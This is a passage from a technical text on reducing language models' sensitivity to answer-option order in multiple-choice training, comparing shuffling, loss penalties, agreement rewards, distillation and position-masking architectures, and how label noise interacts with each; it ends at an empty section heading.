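Shuffling does not correct wrong labels. If a file has 1,000 questions and 300 wrong labels, training on all 24 orders gives the model 24,000 rows, of which 7,200 repeat the same 300 mistakes. In general, $R$ copies of $N$ questions contain only $N$ independent labels.

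New labels from other people would add information. If three people labelled each question independently and each was right 70% of the time, at least two would be right on 78% of the questions. Three shuffled copies of one person's label are either all correct or all wrong, so their accuracy stays at 70%.

The difference also appears in the variance of a training update. Let each of $N$ questions appear in $R$ random orders, and average the contribution of every row. With the model held fixed, the variance of the average is

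$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}}}{R}\right).$$

The first term covers differences between questions, including which labels happen to be wrong, and the second covers differences between option orders for the same question. Adding copies reduces only the second term. The first falls only if the developer adds questions or obtains better labels.

Repetition can also speed up memorisation. One pass over all 24 orders shows the model each mislabelled question 24 times. Because the target letter changes between copies, the model would have to remember which option the annotator marked. This is harder than remembering a letter, but 24 exposures may be enough. It is therefore safer to decide when to stop training by counting how often the model has seen each question than by counting passes over the expanded file.

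Shuffling still helps when labelling errors depend on option position, as with the annotator who marked the first option on 40% of questions, because it spreads the wrong labels across positions instead of leaving them concentrated on A. The model learns the same misconception from each reordered copy if the errors depend on the content of the options.

### Fine-tuning on every order

Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of ordinary and shuffled fine-tuning in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA for one pass, either on the original training questions or on copies covering every order of the options. They then measured accuracy in the original order and the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order. MedMCQA is a set of medical exam questions.

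| Fine-tuning | ARC, original order | ARC, every order right | MedMCQA, original order | MedMCQA, every order right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary | 51.4% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 14.4% |
| All orders | 67.6% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 26.1% |

Training on all orders more than tripled the strict score on ARC-Challenge compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But the model also trained on up to 24 times as many rows. Accuracy in the original order rose by 16 points, which suggests that some of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the shuffling. A fair comparison would have given the unshuffled model 24 passes over its data.

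This objection applies less to the MedMCQA result. Accuracy in the original order rose by only 1.8 points, while the strict score rose by 11.7. The share of originally correct answers that stayed correct in every reordering rose from 32% to 56%. So the model became more consistent without learning much more medicine, although nearly half of its correct answers still depended on the order.

Zong and colleagues compare the strict scores with 25%, the chance level for four options. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because a random guesser would almost never be right in all 24 orders of the options.

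Their tests on MMLU without fine-tuning show how much the choice of orders matters. Llama 2 7B answered 27.3% of the questions correctly in every rotation but only 6.2% in every order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 58.2% and 40.4%. The extra orders also vary the arrangement of the wrong options, which rotation mostly preserves. At least one of the figures for MPT-7B, 2.4% in every rotation and 3.5% in every order, must be wrong, because a question answered correctly in every order is also answered correctly in every rotation.

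They also found that the effect of reordering depended on the symbols beside the options. For Llama 2 13B, the effect with capital letters had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect with lowercase letters, but only 0.36 with the effect with Roman numerals. A model that has learned to ignore order in lists lettered A to D may therefore still be affected by it in lists numbered I to IV, though this experiment did not involve fine-tuning.

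Reshuffling the options after each training pass can improve accuracy without enlarging the dataset. In *QMOS*, Guda, Ashungafac and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on 1,461 questions about telecommunications standards. The fine-tuned model scored 76.9% on 2,000 test questions. Voting over 20 random orders of each test question raised the score to 81.7%. Adding reshuffling during training raised it by another three points, to 84.7%. The study doesn't report the effect of shuffled training without the vote, or whether the model's answers became less dependent on option order.

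### The same rows with and without shuffling

*Maya a1* isolates the effect of shuffling better, because it compares models trained on the same rows for the same number of passes. Researchers at Intel fine-tuned Laya, the Convai Innovations model that Khan and Misri also used. They trained it on 2,818 examples written by a language model and tested it on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options.

| Model | Flip rate | Accuracy, average over orders | Accuracy, correct option first | Accuracy, correct option last |
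|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 25.8% | 69.1% | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned, original order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 88.6% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled each pass | 7.2% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.9% |

Most of the drop in flip rate came from the extra training data. Fine-tuning with the options in their original order lowered the flip rate by 14.4 points, and shuffling them lowered it by another 4.2 without a clear change in accuracy. The 95% interval for the effect of shuffling is 2.2 to 6.4 points, but it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave flip rates of 8.6%, 11.4% and 13.8% without shuffling, and between 7.2% and 9.6% with it. The averages differ by only 2.8 points, and the ranges overlap.

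The correct answers in the training examples were already balanced across positions, so shuffling had no skew to remove. Many questions used a fixed list of options such as "billing, technical, other", so a model trained on the original order could associate billing problems with the first position. Shuffling probably helped by breaking that association. It should have a larger effect on a file with a skewed answer key.

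Another test gave the model options with identical descriptions, so that only their positions and randomly assigned names could influence its choice. With 12 options, the released model gave its most likely position 4.9 times the probability of its least likely. The ratio was 2.2 after shuffled training and 1.4 after unshuffled training. Shuffling made the model's answers to real questions more stable but left a larger position preference when the descriptions were identical. These are single runs, so the difference between 2.2 and 1.4 may be due to the random seed, but a preference clearly remained after shuffling.

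For comparison, the study fine-tuned Laya with a layout that starts every option at the same internal position and prevents the options from influencing one another. This model had a flip rate of 0.5% and an accuracy of 86.0%. Shuffling had reduced the flip rate from the released model's level by about three-quarters as much.

The shuffled and unshuffled runs used the same labels, so the study doesn't show how label noise changes the benefit of shuffling. Khan and Misri's experiments with wrong labels, described earlier, varied the noise but shuffled the options in every run. No published study appears to vary both. Such a study would need a set of clean questions, several rates of random and position-dependent errors, and training with and without shuffling at each rate. Based on the arithmetic, shuffling should help most when the errors depend on position, but how much it would help a real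 model is unknown.

### What remains after shuffled training

In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, on 9,100 questions, with the options in a new random order for each example. These were "System One" models, which return a probability for each option in one step without written reasoning. The team then counted how many answers changed after one shuffle, averaged over five test sets with 2 to 20 options.

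Training with shuffled options made both models less sensitive to option order, mostly in the first pass. Before training, shuffling the options once changed 20.0% of Qwen's answers and 11.9% of Gemma's. After one pass, it changed 7.4% and 7.1%, and after three passes, 5.6% and 6.0%.

One possible reason for this plateau is that a small position preference adds very little to the loss, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed. Teng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

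The trained models still depend on option order, which accuracy in the original order alone does not show. The trained Qwen model scored 77.9% in the original order, but only 74.3% when an answer also had to be right after one shuffle, and 69.6% when it had to be right in every rotation. For Gemma, the figures were 80.4%, 77.8% and 74.9%. Averaging each trained model's predictions over all rotations reduced the share of answers changed by a shuffle to between 2% and 3%, but required running the model once for each option.

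Teng and colleagues also tested the effects of letters and positions separately. Before training, when they changed the options' letters but not their positions, 9.1% of Gemma's answers and 14.0% of Qwen's changed. When they moved the options but let each keep its letter, 12.0% and 22.7% changed. They conclude that the dependence comes mainly from position, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that letter preference was the main cause in the older models they tested.

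After three passes of training, reordering the options while each kept its letter still changed 8.4% and 6.8% of the two models' answers, more than a full shuffle did. These figures may overstate the role of position. The models had trained only on lists lettered in the usual order, so some answers may have changed because an order such as C, A, D, B was unfamiliar.

Sorting the options alphabetically is an alternative to shuffling. Every order of the same options then produces the same prompt, so a shuffle can't change the answer. But the model still uses position. When Teng and colleagues reversed the sorting from A–Z to Z–A, two models changed 7.2% and 8.5% of their answers.

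Their own method, Prism-1, has the model score each option in a separate block with no access to the others. Shuffling the options never changed its answers. It scored 79.5% with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, close to the accuracy of the models trained on shuffled options when tested in the original order. On a test set unlike the training data, it trailed those models by about four points. It is also poorly suited to questions that require comparing options, such as "which is the odd one out?"

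The companion study, *Consider, Then Choose*, found order effects in systems that other developers had already trained to choose among options. Torchcast AI's Torchcast 12B and Jared Palmer's Kev 9B had both been trained on BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' messages. On 20 of its categories, shuffling the options once still changed 11.7% of Torchcast's answers and 7.0% of Kev's. Training on a task therefore does not guarantee that a model ignores option order. The study doesn't compare versions of either system trained with and without shuffling, so it can't show how much shuffling during training helped or would have helped them.

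Teng and colleagues measured 8.8% for Torchcast on the same 20 categories, which shows how much such figures can vary with the test set-up. Their own models, trained with shuffled options on those categories, changed 5.4% (Gemma) and 3.3% (Qwen) of their answers. They also tested two commercial systems, TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13 and Inception's Mercury Decide. Averaged over the five test sets, one shuffle changed 4.7% of Jev's answers and 7.6% of Mercury's, while repeating the identical question changed only 1.3% and 0.7%.

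Huang and colleagues propose Runoff, a test-time remedy that scores each option alone, keeps the leading few, and compares those in every rotation. When they used it with Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, shuffling the options no longer changed the answer. Runoff scored 65.8% on average, compared with 63.5% for a single ordinary answer and 66.8% for averaging over all rotations. It did worse than averaging on MMLU-Pro, where the first step more often discarded the correct answer.

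### Swapping answers when training a judge

Developers also train language models as judges that pick the better of two answers to a request. With only two answers, shuffling means swapping them, and covering both orders only doubles the data. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) included such swaps when they trained JudgeLM on verdicts from GPT-4. Any written verdict must also change, because "the first answer is more accurate" becomes false after the swap.

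Human preferences are a noisy source of labels, and swapping repeats a rater's wrong verdicts just as shuffling repeats wrong answers. But it removes the incentive to favour a position whether or not a verdict is right. Let $d$ be the judge's log-odds, based on content, in favour of the answer that the rater preferred, and let $s$ be its added preference for whichever answer comes first. The loss over the two orders is

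$$\ln\left(1+e^{-(d+s)}\right)+\ln\left(1+e^{-(d-s)}\right).$$

For any value of $d$, this is lowest when $s$ is zero. If the rater chose the worse answer, $d$ is negative and training moves the judge's content scores in the wrong direction, but the best value of $s$ is still zero.

The correction is strongest on close pairs, where raters are least reliable. A position preference of 0.5 adds 0.062 to the loss when the judge rates the two answers equally good, but only 0.011 when $d$ is 3. A developer who discards close pairs to reduce label noise would therefore lose much of the benefit of swapping.

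The headline questions in Teng and colleagues' tests call for a similar kind of judgement, since which of two headlines drew more clicks depends on many things besides the wording. After training with shuffled options, swapping the headlines still changed 22% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's. In the original order, the models scored 11 and 6 points higher than Prism-1, but that lead disappeared when an answer had to be right in both orders. The percentages are rough because the test has only about 100 such questions, but they are several times the average over all the tests, as one would expect if position matters most where the content gives little guidance.

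### When another shortcut takes over

Removing one shortcut does not ensure that a model learns the content. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained models on artificial tasks and added examples that contradicted an easy cue. The added examples often made performance worse before improving it, and they helped less when the intended feature was much harder to extract than the cue. Noisy labels could worsen this problem in multiple-choice training because they also weaken the evidence for the content.

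Joshi and He (2022) found that models trained on examples that people had edited to change the correct label learned the features that the edits changed but could neglect other useful ones. The edits also sometimes strengthened existing misleading correlations. Similarly, shuffling the options does not remove cues in their length and wording.

The measures based on reordering can't detect reliance on such cues. A model that always chooses the longest option has a flip rate of zero, because the longest option stays the same wherever it appears. A developer who shuffles the options in the training data and sees the flip rate fall still has to test the model on reworded options.

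## Losses and architectures that tie the answer to the option's content

Training on shuffled options reduces a model's dependence on their order but doesn't eliminate it. Stronger methods change the loss to penalise answers that follow the letter or position, or change the network so that it can't detect the order.

| Method | Needs an answer key | Main cost in training | Same answer in every order |
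|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise wrong pairs of letter and option | Yes | A second target for each question | Not guaranteed |
| Reward agreement across orders | Depends on the method | Several orders of each question | Not guaranteed |
| Distil an average over orders | No | Running a large model on every order | Not guaranteed |
| Hide the order from the network | No, but retraining may use one | Retraining to recover accuracy | Yes, apart from rounding errors |

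### Penalising wrong pairs of letter and option

Xue and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between each option's text and its letter. They first added the option's text to the target, so the model learned to write "C" followed by that text instead of "C" alone.

On MMLU, the mean change in accuracy from moving the correct answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 points for Llama 2 7B but rose from 3.8 to 5.6 for the 13B model. On CommonsenseQA, the smaller model got slightly worse on this measure and the larger one slightly better. Accuracy in the original order fell a little for both models on both datasets.

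The loss may explain why the text helped so little. It averages over all the tokens in the target, so in a twelve-token target the letter contributes only a twelfth of the loss. The other tokens come after the letter, and the model can predict them by copying the text printed beside that letter in the question. This trains the model to look up an option's text from its letter, but answering a question requires it to pick the letter that belongs to the correct text.

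Xue and colleagues then gave the letter extra weight by adding

$$0.1\,(1-p)^2(-\log p)$$

to the loss, where $p$ is the probability of the correct letter. The term is 0.078 when $p$ is 0.25 and almost zero when $p$ is 0.9, so it mainly affects questions the model has not yet learned.

Their full method, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF), also trains on negative examples. For each question, the program picks the text of a wrong option at random and puts a random letter in front of it. On the map question, one such pair is "B" followed by the exercise of drawing the classroom, which actually stands at A. The loss on a negative example $y$ with $T$ tokens is

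$$L_{\text{neg}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log\lambda\right).$$

Training lowers the probability of the wrong pair until its average log-probability per token falls below $\log\lambda$, and then the penalty stops. Xue and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. At 0.01, a ten-token pair has to fall below a probability of $10^{-20}$. (One of their formulas has the two terms the other way round, which would raise the probability of wrong pairs, but their description and their combined formula agree with the version above.)

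Three wrong options and four letters give twelve possible pairs for the negative examples. In three of these pairs the text has its own letter, so they penalise a wrong answer but don't teach the link between letter and text.

| Training on MMLU | 7B, mean change | 7B, accuracy | 13B, mean change | 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 | 54.6% | 3.8 | 59.2% |
| Letter and text | 4.7 | 53.8% | 5.6 | 58.6% |
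| Letter and text, extra weight on the letter | 3.0 | 54.4% | 3.1 | 58.7% |
| PIF | 2.7 | 55.0% | 3.0 | 60.0% |
| One extra shuffled copy of each question | 2.7 | 54.3% | not reported | not reported |

The extra weight on the letter accounts for most of the improvement, and PIF adds only 0.3 and 0.1 points. PIF starts from the model trained with the extra weight. When Xue and colleagues started it from the original Llama 2 7B instead, the mean change was 7.9 points, no better than training on letters alone. The negative examples were therefore not enough by themselves, and some of PIF's advantage may come from the additional round of training.

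Plain shuffling matched PIF's mean change on the 7B model in about the same training time, but accuracy was 0.7 points lower. The 13B model still had a considerable preference after PIF. Its accuracy ranged from 56.8% when the correct answers were at D to 64.8% when they were at C, a gap of 8.0 points, compared with 9.8 after training on letters alone.

Xue and colleagues attribute the bias to a weak link between the options' letters and their text. As evidence, they show that mean accuracy change and plurality agreement moved in opposite directions in 11 of 12 comparisons. But option order affects both measures, so they would probably be correlated whatever caused the bias.

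They also suspect the training data, because CommonsenseQA has a balanced answer key and produced less bias than MMLU. But the MMLU key doesn't explain the direction of the bias. A was the rarest correct letter in the training set, at 22.2%, yet the 7B model trained on letters alone did best when the correct answers were at A. The models also scored about 80% on CommonsenseQA, so there were fewer uncertain questions where a preference could affect the answer.

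*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* reports a later test of PIF on Llama-3.1-8B. PIF barely changed plurality agreement on a sample of MMLU, from 68.9% to 69.1%, but accuracy fell from 60.8% to 54.3% on PreferenceBench, where the model picks the better of two responses.

### Rewarding agreement across orders

PIF handles each order of a question's options separately. Permutation-Aware GRPO (PA-GRPO) compares the model's answers across orders and rewards agreement. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same prompt several times. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

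PA-GRPO shows each four-option question in five orders: the four rotations and the reverse of the original. The reverse order breaks up the neighbouring pairs that rotation preserves. The model writes eight replies to each order, 40 in all, and the program converts each chosen letter back into the option it stood for. When the model compares two responses, there are only two orders, so it writes 16 replies.

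A reply gets +1 if it matches the recorded answer and −1 if it doesn't. It also gets $+\lambda$ if it agrees with the most common answer among the 40, and $-\lambda$ otherwise. If two answers tie for most common, every reply gets $-\lambda$. For pairwise comparisons, the program instead pairs each reply in one order with a reply in the other and checks whether both chose the same response. Small extra rewards depend on length and format.

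The advantage of a reply, which determines how strongly training promotes or discourages it, is

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $r$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the replies in all the orders, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ordinary GRPO calculates the mean separately for each order, so a reply can look good merely by beating others written under the same unfavourable order.

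The agreement reward can work against the accuracy reward. These totals leave out length and format:

| Reply | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label and the majority | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Matches the label only | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Matches the majority only | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Matches neither | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

The study used $\lambda = 1$. Suppose 24 of the 40 replies choose the same wrong option, ten choose the correct one and six choose others. With the accuracy reward alone, each correct reply would have an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Adding the agreement reward would give both the correct replies and the majority's wrong replies an advantage of +0.42, and the other six replies −2.38. Training on this question would then no longer favour the correct answer over the most common wrong one. At $\lambda = 2$, it would favour the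 wrong one.

In the experiments, changing $\lambda$ had little effect. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 66.4% on the MMLU sample and from 32.1% to 31.4% on the graduate-level science test GPQA.

The study's training data were MMLU questions and pairs of chatbot responses with human votes, limited to items on which Llama-3.1-8B had changed its answer under reordering. The table below compares the original models with models trained by PA-GRPO and by ordinary GRPO on the same reordered prompts. In MT-Bench, the model picks the better of two chatbot responses. "Agreement" is plurality agreement over 24 orders for the multiple-choice questions, and the share of pairs given the same verdict in both orders for MT-Bench.

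| Model and test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, PA-GRPO | Agreement, original | Agreement, GRPO | Agreement, PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.5% | 32.1% | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU sample | 54.2% | 67.3% | 67.9% | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 59.6% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 40.4% | 53.2% | 54.1% | 59.9% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
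| Qwen3-32B, MMLU sample | 76.5% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 78.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO. The additions in PA-GRPO raised agreement by a further 0.4 to 7.4 points in these rows. Each addition alone raised agreement less than the two together. On MT-Bench, the agreement reward alone raised Llama's agreement from 80.6% to 83.1%, and the shared mean alone raised it to 84.2%.

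The results on another judging test, JudgeBench, contradict each other. Llama was right in both orders on 32.4% of pairs and consistent on 58.3%, so its average accuracy could not exceed 53.3%, yet the study reports 57.1%.

After training, Llama was still more sensitive to an option's position than to its letter. On six of the seven tests, changing only the letters altered its verdicts less often than changing only the positions. On JudgeBench, for example, it gave the same verdict on 79.0% of pairs when only the letters changed and 45.5% when only the positions changed. PreferenceBench was the exception, at 62.8% for letters and 66.9% for positions. Both figures are far below the 87.2% it reached there when letters and positions changed together, as they did in training. Developers whose users might see lists with unusual labels should therefore test those lists separately.

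### Learning from the model's own answers

A model can learn to agree with itself without an answer key. Guda and colleagues fine-tuned models of about three billion parameters with a loss that measures how much each option's probability varies across orders. With the sums written out in full, it is

$$L = \sum_{\pi}\sum_{o}\left(\log P(o \mid \pi) - \log \bar P(o)\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{\pi} H(\pi),$$

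where $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of option $o$ under order $\pi$, and $\bar P(o)$ is its average over the orders. $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the answer under that order, which is highest when all options are equally probable. Without this second term, the model could reach a loss of zero by giving every option the same probability.

A model that always picks A does badly on this loss because each option's probability changes sharply when that option moves into or out of first place. A model that always picks the longest option does as well as one that always picks the correct option. Its probabilities stay the same in every order, so the first term is zero, and the second term approaches zero as the model becomes more confident.

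The corrections were tiny, with a LoRA rank of 1. Averaged over three models and four datasets, the variance of the probabilities across option orders fell by 58%, and the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed fell by 52%. The detailed results for one model, Phi-2, are much weaker. On three of the datasets, its variance fell by only 16% to 20%, and its share of changed answers fell by less than 2%.

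Guda and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on the others, and Phi-2 did far better in this test. Training it on science questions from ARC reduced its share of changed answers on the other datasets by an average of 76%. Oddly, the method worked much better on unfamiliar data than on the dataset used for training, and the study does not explain why.

Distillation uses the answers from many orders more directly. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, ran a large "teacher" model on every order of a question and averaged the probabilities for each option. They then trained a much smaller "student" to predict the average from a single order. The training loss uses no labels, but they chose which version of the student to keep by its accuracy on labelled validation questions.

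On RACE++, an extended version of the RACE reading test, the teacher model was Llama 2 7B and the students had 110 or 330 million parameters. The teacher scored 61.2% with one option order and 68.3% with the average over orders, so position effects had been obscuring some of its ability.

| Model on RACE++ | Accuracy | Sensitivity to order |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 |
| Teacher, average of all orders | 68.3% | 0 |
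| DeBERTa-base, distilled | 26.9% | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa-large, distilled | 47.9% | 0.11 |
| DeBERTa-base, correcting a teacher answer | 64.1% | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa-large, correcting a teacher answer | 68.1% | 0.25 |

Sensitivity here is the average difference between the probabilities a model gives under two orders of the options. The smaller distilled student has almost no sensitivity, but its accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its low sensitivity shows only that its answers hardly depended on the order, which is also true of a model that gives every option a probability of 0.25.

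The correcting students did much better because they also saw the teacher's answer to the same question in one order. But they were more sensitive to order, and each test question still required running the large teacher. Direct distillation worked better for comparing summaries. A distilled DeBERTa-large judged coherence correctly on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 61.6% for its 11-billion-parameter teacher in one order and 68.9% for the teacher's average across orders.

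Distillation requires extra compute mainly during training, since a four-option question has 24 possible orders. Liusie and colleagues found that sampling 32 answers per question, each from a random order, was enough to approximate the average. The correcting student needed about 30,000 training questions to match the averaged teacher on RACE++ and about 2,000 examples on the coherence task.

### Hiding the order from the network

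A language model detects option order in two ways. It assigns each token a position number, which affects how strongly other tokens attend to it (take information from it). The model also lets each token attend only to earlier tokens, so it processes the first option without information from the others and the last option with information from all of them.

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed both differences in models that accept images and text. They gave every option the same starting position. If the question ends at position 50, every option starts at position 51, and the text after the options starts beyond the end of the longest one. They also blocked attention between options, so each option can attend to the question and to its own earlier tokens. The final tokens, where the model forms its answer, can attend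 to all the options.

Cheng and colleagues tied position numbers and attention to each option's content instead of its place in the list. Before these changes, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the same answer in all 24 orders of the options on 49.3% of 75 questions about images. Making both changes raised this figure to 96.0%, but changing only the position numbers lowered it to 20.0%, and changing only the attention lowered it to 26.7%.

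With shared positions and blocked attention, the figure was 93.3%. The remaining differences came from rounding, since adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. With higher numerical precision, no answer changed with the order of the options.

The design hides an option's position from the model but not its letter. If the list is always lettered A to D, moving an option changes its letter, so the model's prior preference for certain letters can still change the answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore removed the letters and scored the text of each option.

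Changing the network without retraining it often lowers accuracy, because the original weights learned to work with ordinary positions and attention. Cheng and colleagues tested three models in eight settings, in which they reordered options, images, worked examples, or the image and the question. Consistency improved in all 24 combinations, but average accuracy fell in 18.

Blocking attention between parts of the input is particularly harmful when those parts need to interact. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures, rose from 56.5% to 79.9% when the image and the question could attend to each other while keeping their shared positions. Prism-1 is poorly suited to questions that require comparing answer options, and two-way attention between the options could similarly help with these.

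Cheng and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by using the original model as a teacher and training only the attention layers of the modified one. The teacher answered each training question with the options in their original order, and the student learned to match its probabilities. Because the student's output doesn't depend on that order, it can't directly copy the teacher's position bias. If the answers are well spread over the positions, that bias should act like random noise in the student's training.

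This training beat ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers by 1.95 to 4.20 points in average accuracy when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly under every option order. Its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of a vote over the model's answers under many orders, and it needed only one run per question.

The text-only Laya model with a similar layout, described earlier, was also about as accurate as its shuffled counterpart and had a flip rate of 0.5%.

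### Consistent and wrong

A perfectly consistent model can still be wrong on most questions. With shared positions, blocked attention and higher precision, LLaVA answered 29 of the 75 image questions correctly in all 24 option orders and the other 46 incorrectly in all 24.

Training for agreement can turn answers that change with option order into consistent errors, as the MT-Bench results show. Before PA-GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same verdict in both orders on 25.2% of pairs. It was right in both orders on 22.2% of pairs, so it was consistently wrong on 3.0%. After training, it was consistently right on 71.7% and consistently wrong on 16.3%.

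Agreement therefore became weaker evidence of a correct answer. About 88% of the original model's consistent verdicts were right, compared with 81% after PA-GRPO. Ordinary GRPO had almost the same effect, so the agreement reward is not the only cause. The few pairs on which the original model was consistent were probably the easy ones. Developers who use agreement to decide which answers to trust should remeasure its reliability after training.

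Training for consistency can also reduce accuracy. Guda and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the eight-option science questions in QASC and tested it on their other datasets. The variance across option orders fell by 86%, but accuracy fell by 8.5% relative to the original model.

Agreement across orders also says nothing about whether a recorded label is right.

### How these methods would handle wrong labels

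None of the experiments above varied the rate of label noise. The human votes used to train PA-GRPO must include some mistakes, but the study did not measure how those mistakes affected the results. The effects of wrong labels therefore have to be worked out from the losses.

PIF could make a wrong label more harmful because it builds its negative examples from the options that the answer key marks as wrong. If the key is mistaken on a four-option question, one of the three options marked wrong is correct. Training then raises the probability of the option wrongly marked correct and, in a third of cases, also lowers the probability of the correct option's text.

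PA-GRPO's agreement reward could protect against a wrong label. If the label is wrong but most of the model's replies are correct, the correct replies lose a point for accuracy and gain one for agreement. Replies that match the wrong label gain a point for accuracy and lose one for agreement, so training does not favour them over the majority. When the label is correct and the majority is wrong, as in the example with 40 replies, the agreement reward also stops training from favouring the correct answer. The reward is therefore useful on questions where the majority is more often right than the label, and harmful where the label is more often right.

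The losses used by Guda and colleagues and by Liusie and colleagues don't use labels, so a wrong answer key can't affect them directly. It can still affect the result if the developer first fine-tunes the model or teacher on the noisy data. Averaging over option orders would then cancel a preference for A that the teacher had learned from a careless annotator's labels, but it wouldn't remove learned errors about the subject.

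A network that can't detect the order of the options can't learn to choose one because it comes first. If the options were in random order, an annotator who sometimes marks A without reading produces errors with no pattern that the network can detect. The network can still learn errors that depend on the options' content, as it can after shuffling.

### Finding the examples that teach a shortcut

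All these methods are meant to make a model's answers independent of option order. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead try to identify the training examples that promote any kind of shortcut. Their method uses each example's gradient, the direction in which training on that example would change the model's weights.

They first compare this gradient with the average gradient on a small validation set that rewards the intended reasoning. The alignment $A$ is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. They then calculate $R$, the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer as opposed to the written reasoning before it. The score is

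$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5),$$

and the example's weight in training is $e^{-3S}$. An example with an alignment of 0 and 80% of its gradient on the answer has a score of 0.6 and a weight of 0.17. An example with an alignment of 0.5 and 40% on the answer keeps its full weight.

Only the first part of the score is useful for answer-only targets. If the target is just a letter, $R$ is always 1, which multiplies every example's weight by 0.22 and so doesn't help distinguish between examples.

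The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. If the alignment is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense when the alignment is negative, because that part would make the model worse on the validation set. But when the alignment is between 0 and 0.3, the formula removes the part that would have improved the model.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks, using a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, far smaller than the language models above. One task was to determine whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. In the training data, 70% of examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule, while the validation and test data followed only the true rule.

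This set-up resembles systematic label noise, because the shortcut rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. If the numbers were digits drawn evenly from 0 to 9, the two rules would disagree on 25% of pairs, and about 17.5% of the training labels would be wrong. Ordinary training averaged 68.8% accuracy over the three tasks. Cao and colleagues report that their method made the models significantly more robust.

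The method depends on a validation set without the shortcut. If the careless annotator who favours A also labelled the validation questions, examples that teach "choose A" would align well with the validation gradient and keep their weight. A developer with a noisy file would therefore need a small set of carefully checked questions, and could also use it to measure how often the training labels are wrong.

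## Building reasoning targets from noisy labels

Most of the methods so far train the model on the answer letter, with or without the option's text. A developer can instead train it to write reasoning as well, so the loss also covers the reasoning tokens. A larger teacher model usually writes this reasoning, often with the recorded answers as a guide. If a recorded answer is wrong, the teacher can write a whole paragraph justifying it, and the model then trains on that paragraph as well as the wrong letter.

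### Four targets for one question

The Chilean exam question on reading a plan, whose correct answer is C, could have any of these targets:

| Target | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Letter only | C |
| Letter, then explanation | C. Pupils have to read the map to say where places lie. |
| Reasoning, then letter | The aim is to check reading, so pupils need a finished map in front of them. The answer is C. |
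| Assessment of each option, chosen content, letter | Drawing the classroom tests making a plan. Explaining symbols tests only part of reading one. Saying where places lie tests reading directly. Finding coordinates asks for more than a simple plan needs. Best: have them say where places lie on a map. C |

A language model generates text from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer letter cannot affect that letter at test time. Training on the explanation may still change the weights used to predict the letter, but the model must predict it without any written reasoning.

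*Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training on written reasoning, compares putting the reasoning before the answer letter with putting it after. Reasoning first lets the model break a problem into parts, but it is slow, a small early mistake can lead to a wrong answer, and the answer sometimes contradicts the reasoning. Putting the letter first is faster and keeps mistakes in the explanation from affecting the answer. The survey recommends this order mainly for small models and simple tasks, and it had been validated only on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

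With the full assessment, the chosen option's text comes before the final letter, so the model only has to find that text in the list and copy the letter beside it. The model chooses the option earlier. All four options in the example begin with "have them", so it commits to one at the next word: "draw", "explain", "say" or "find".

### How much the answer letter counts in the loss

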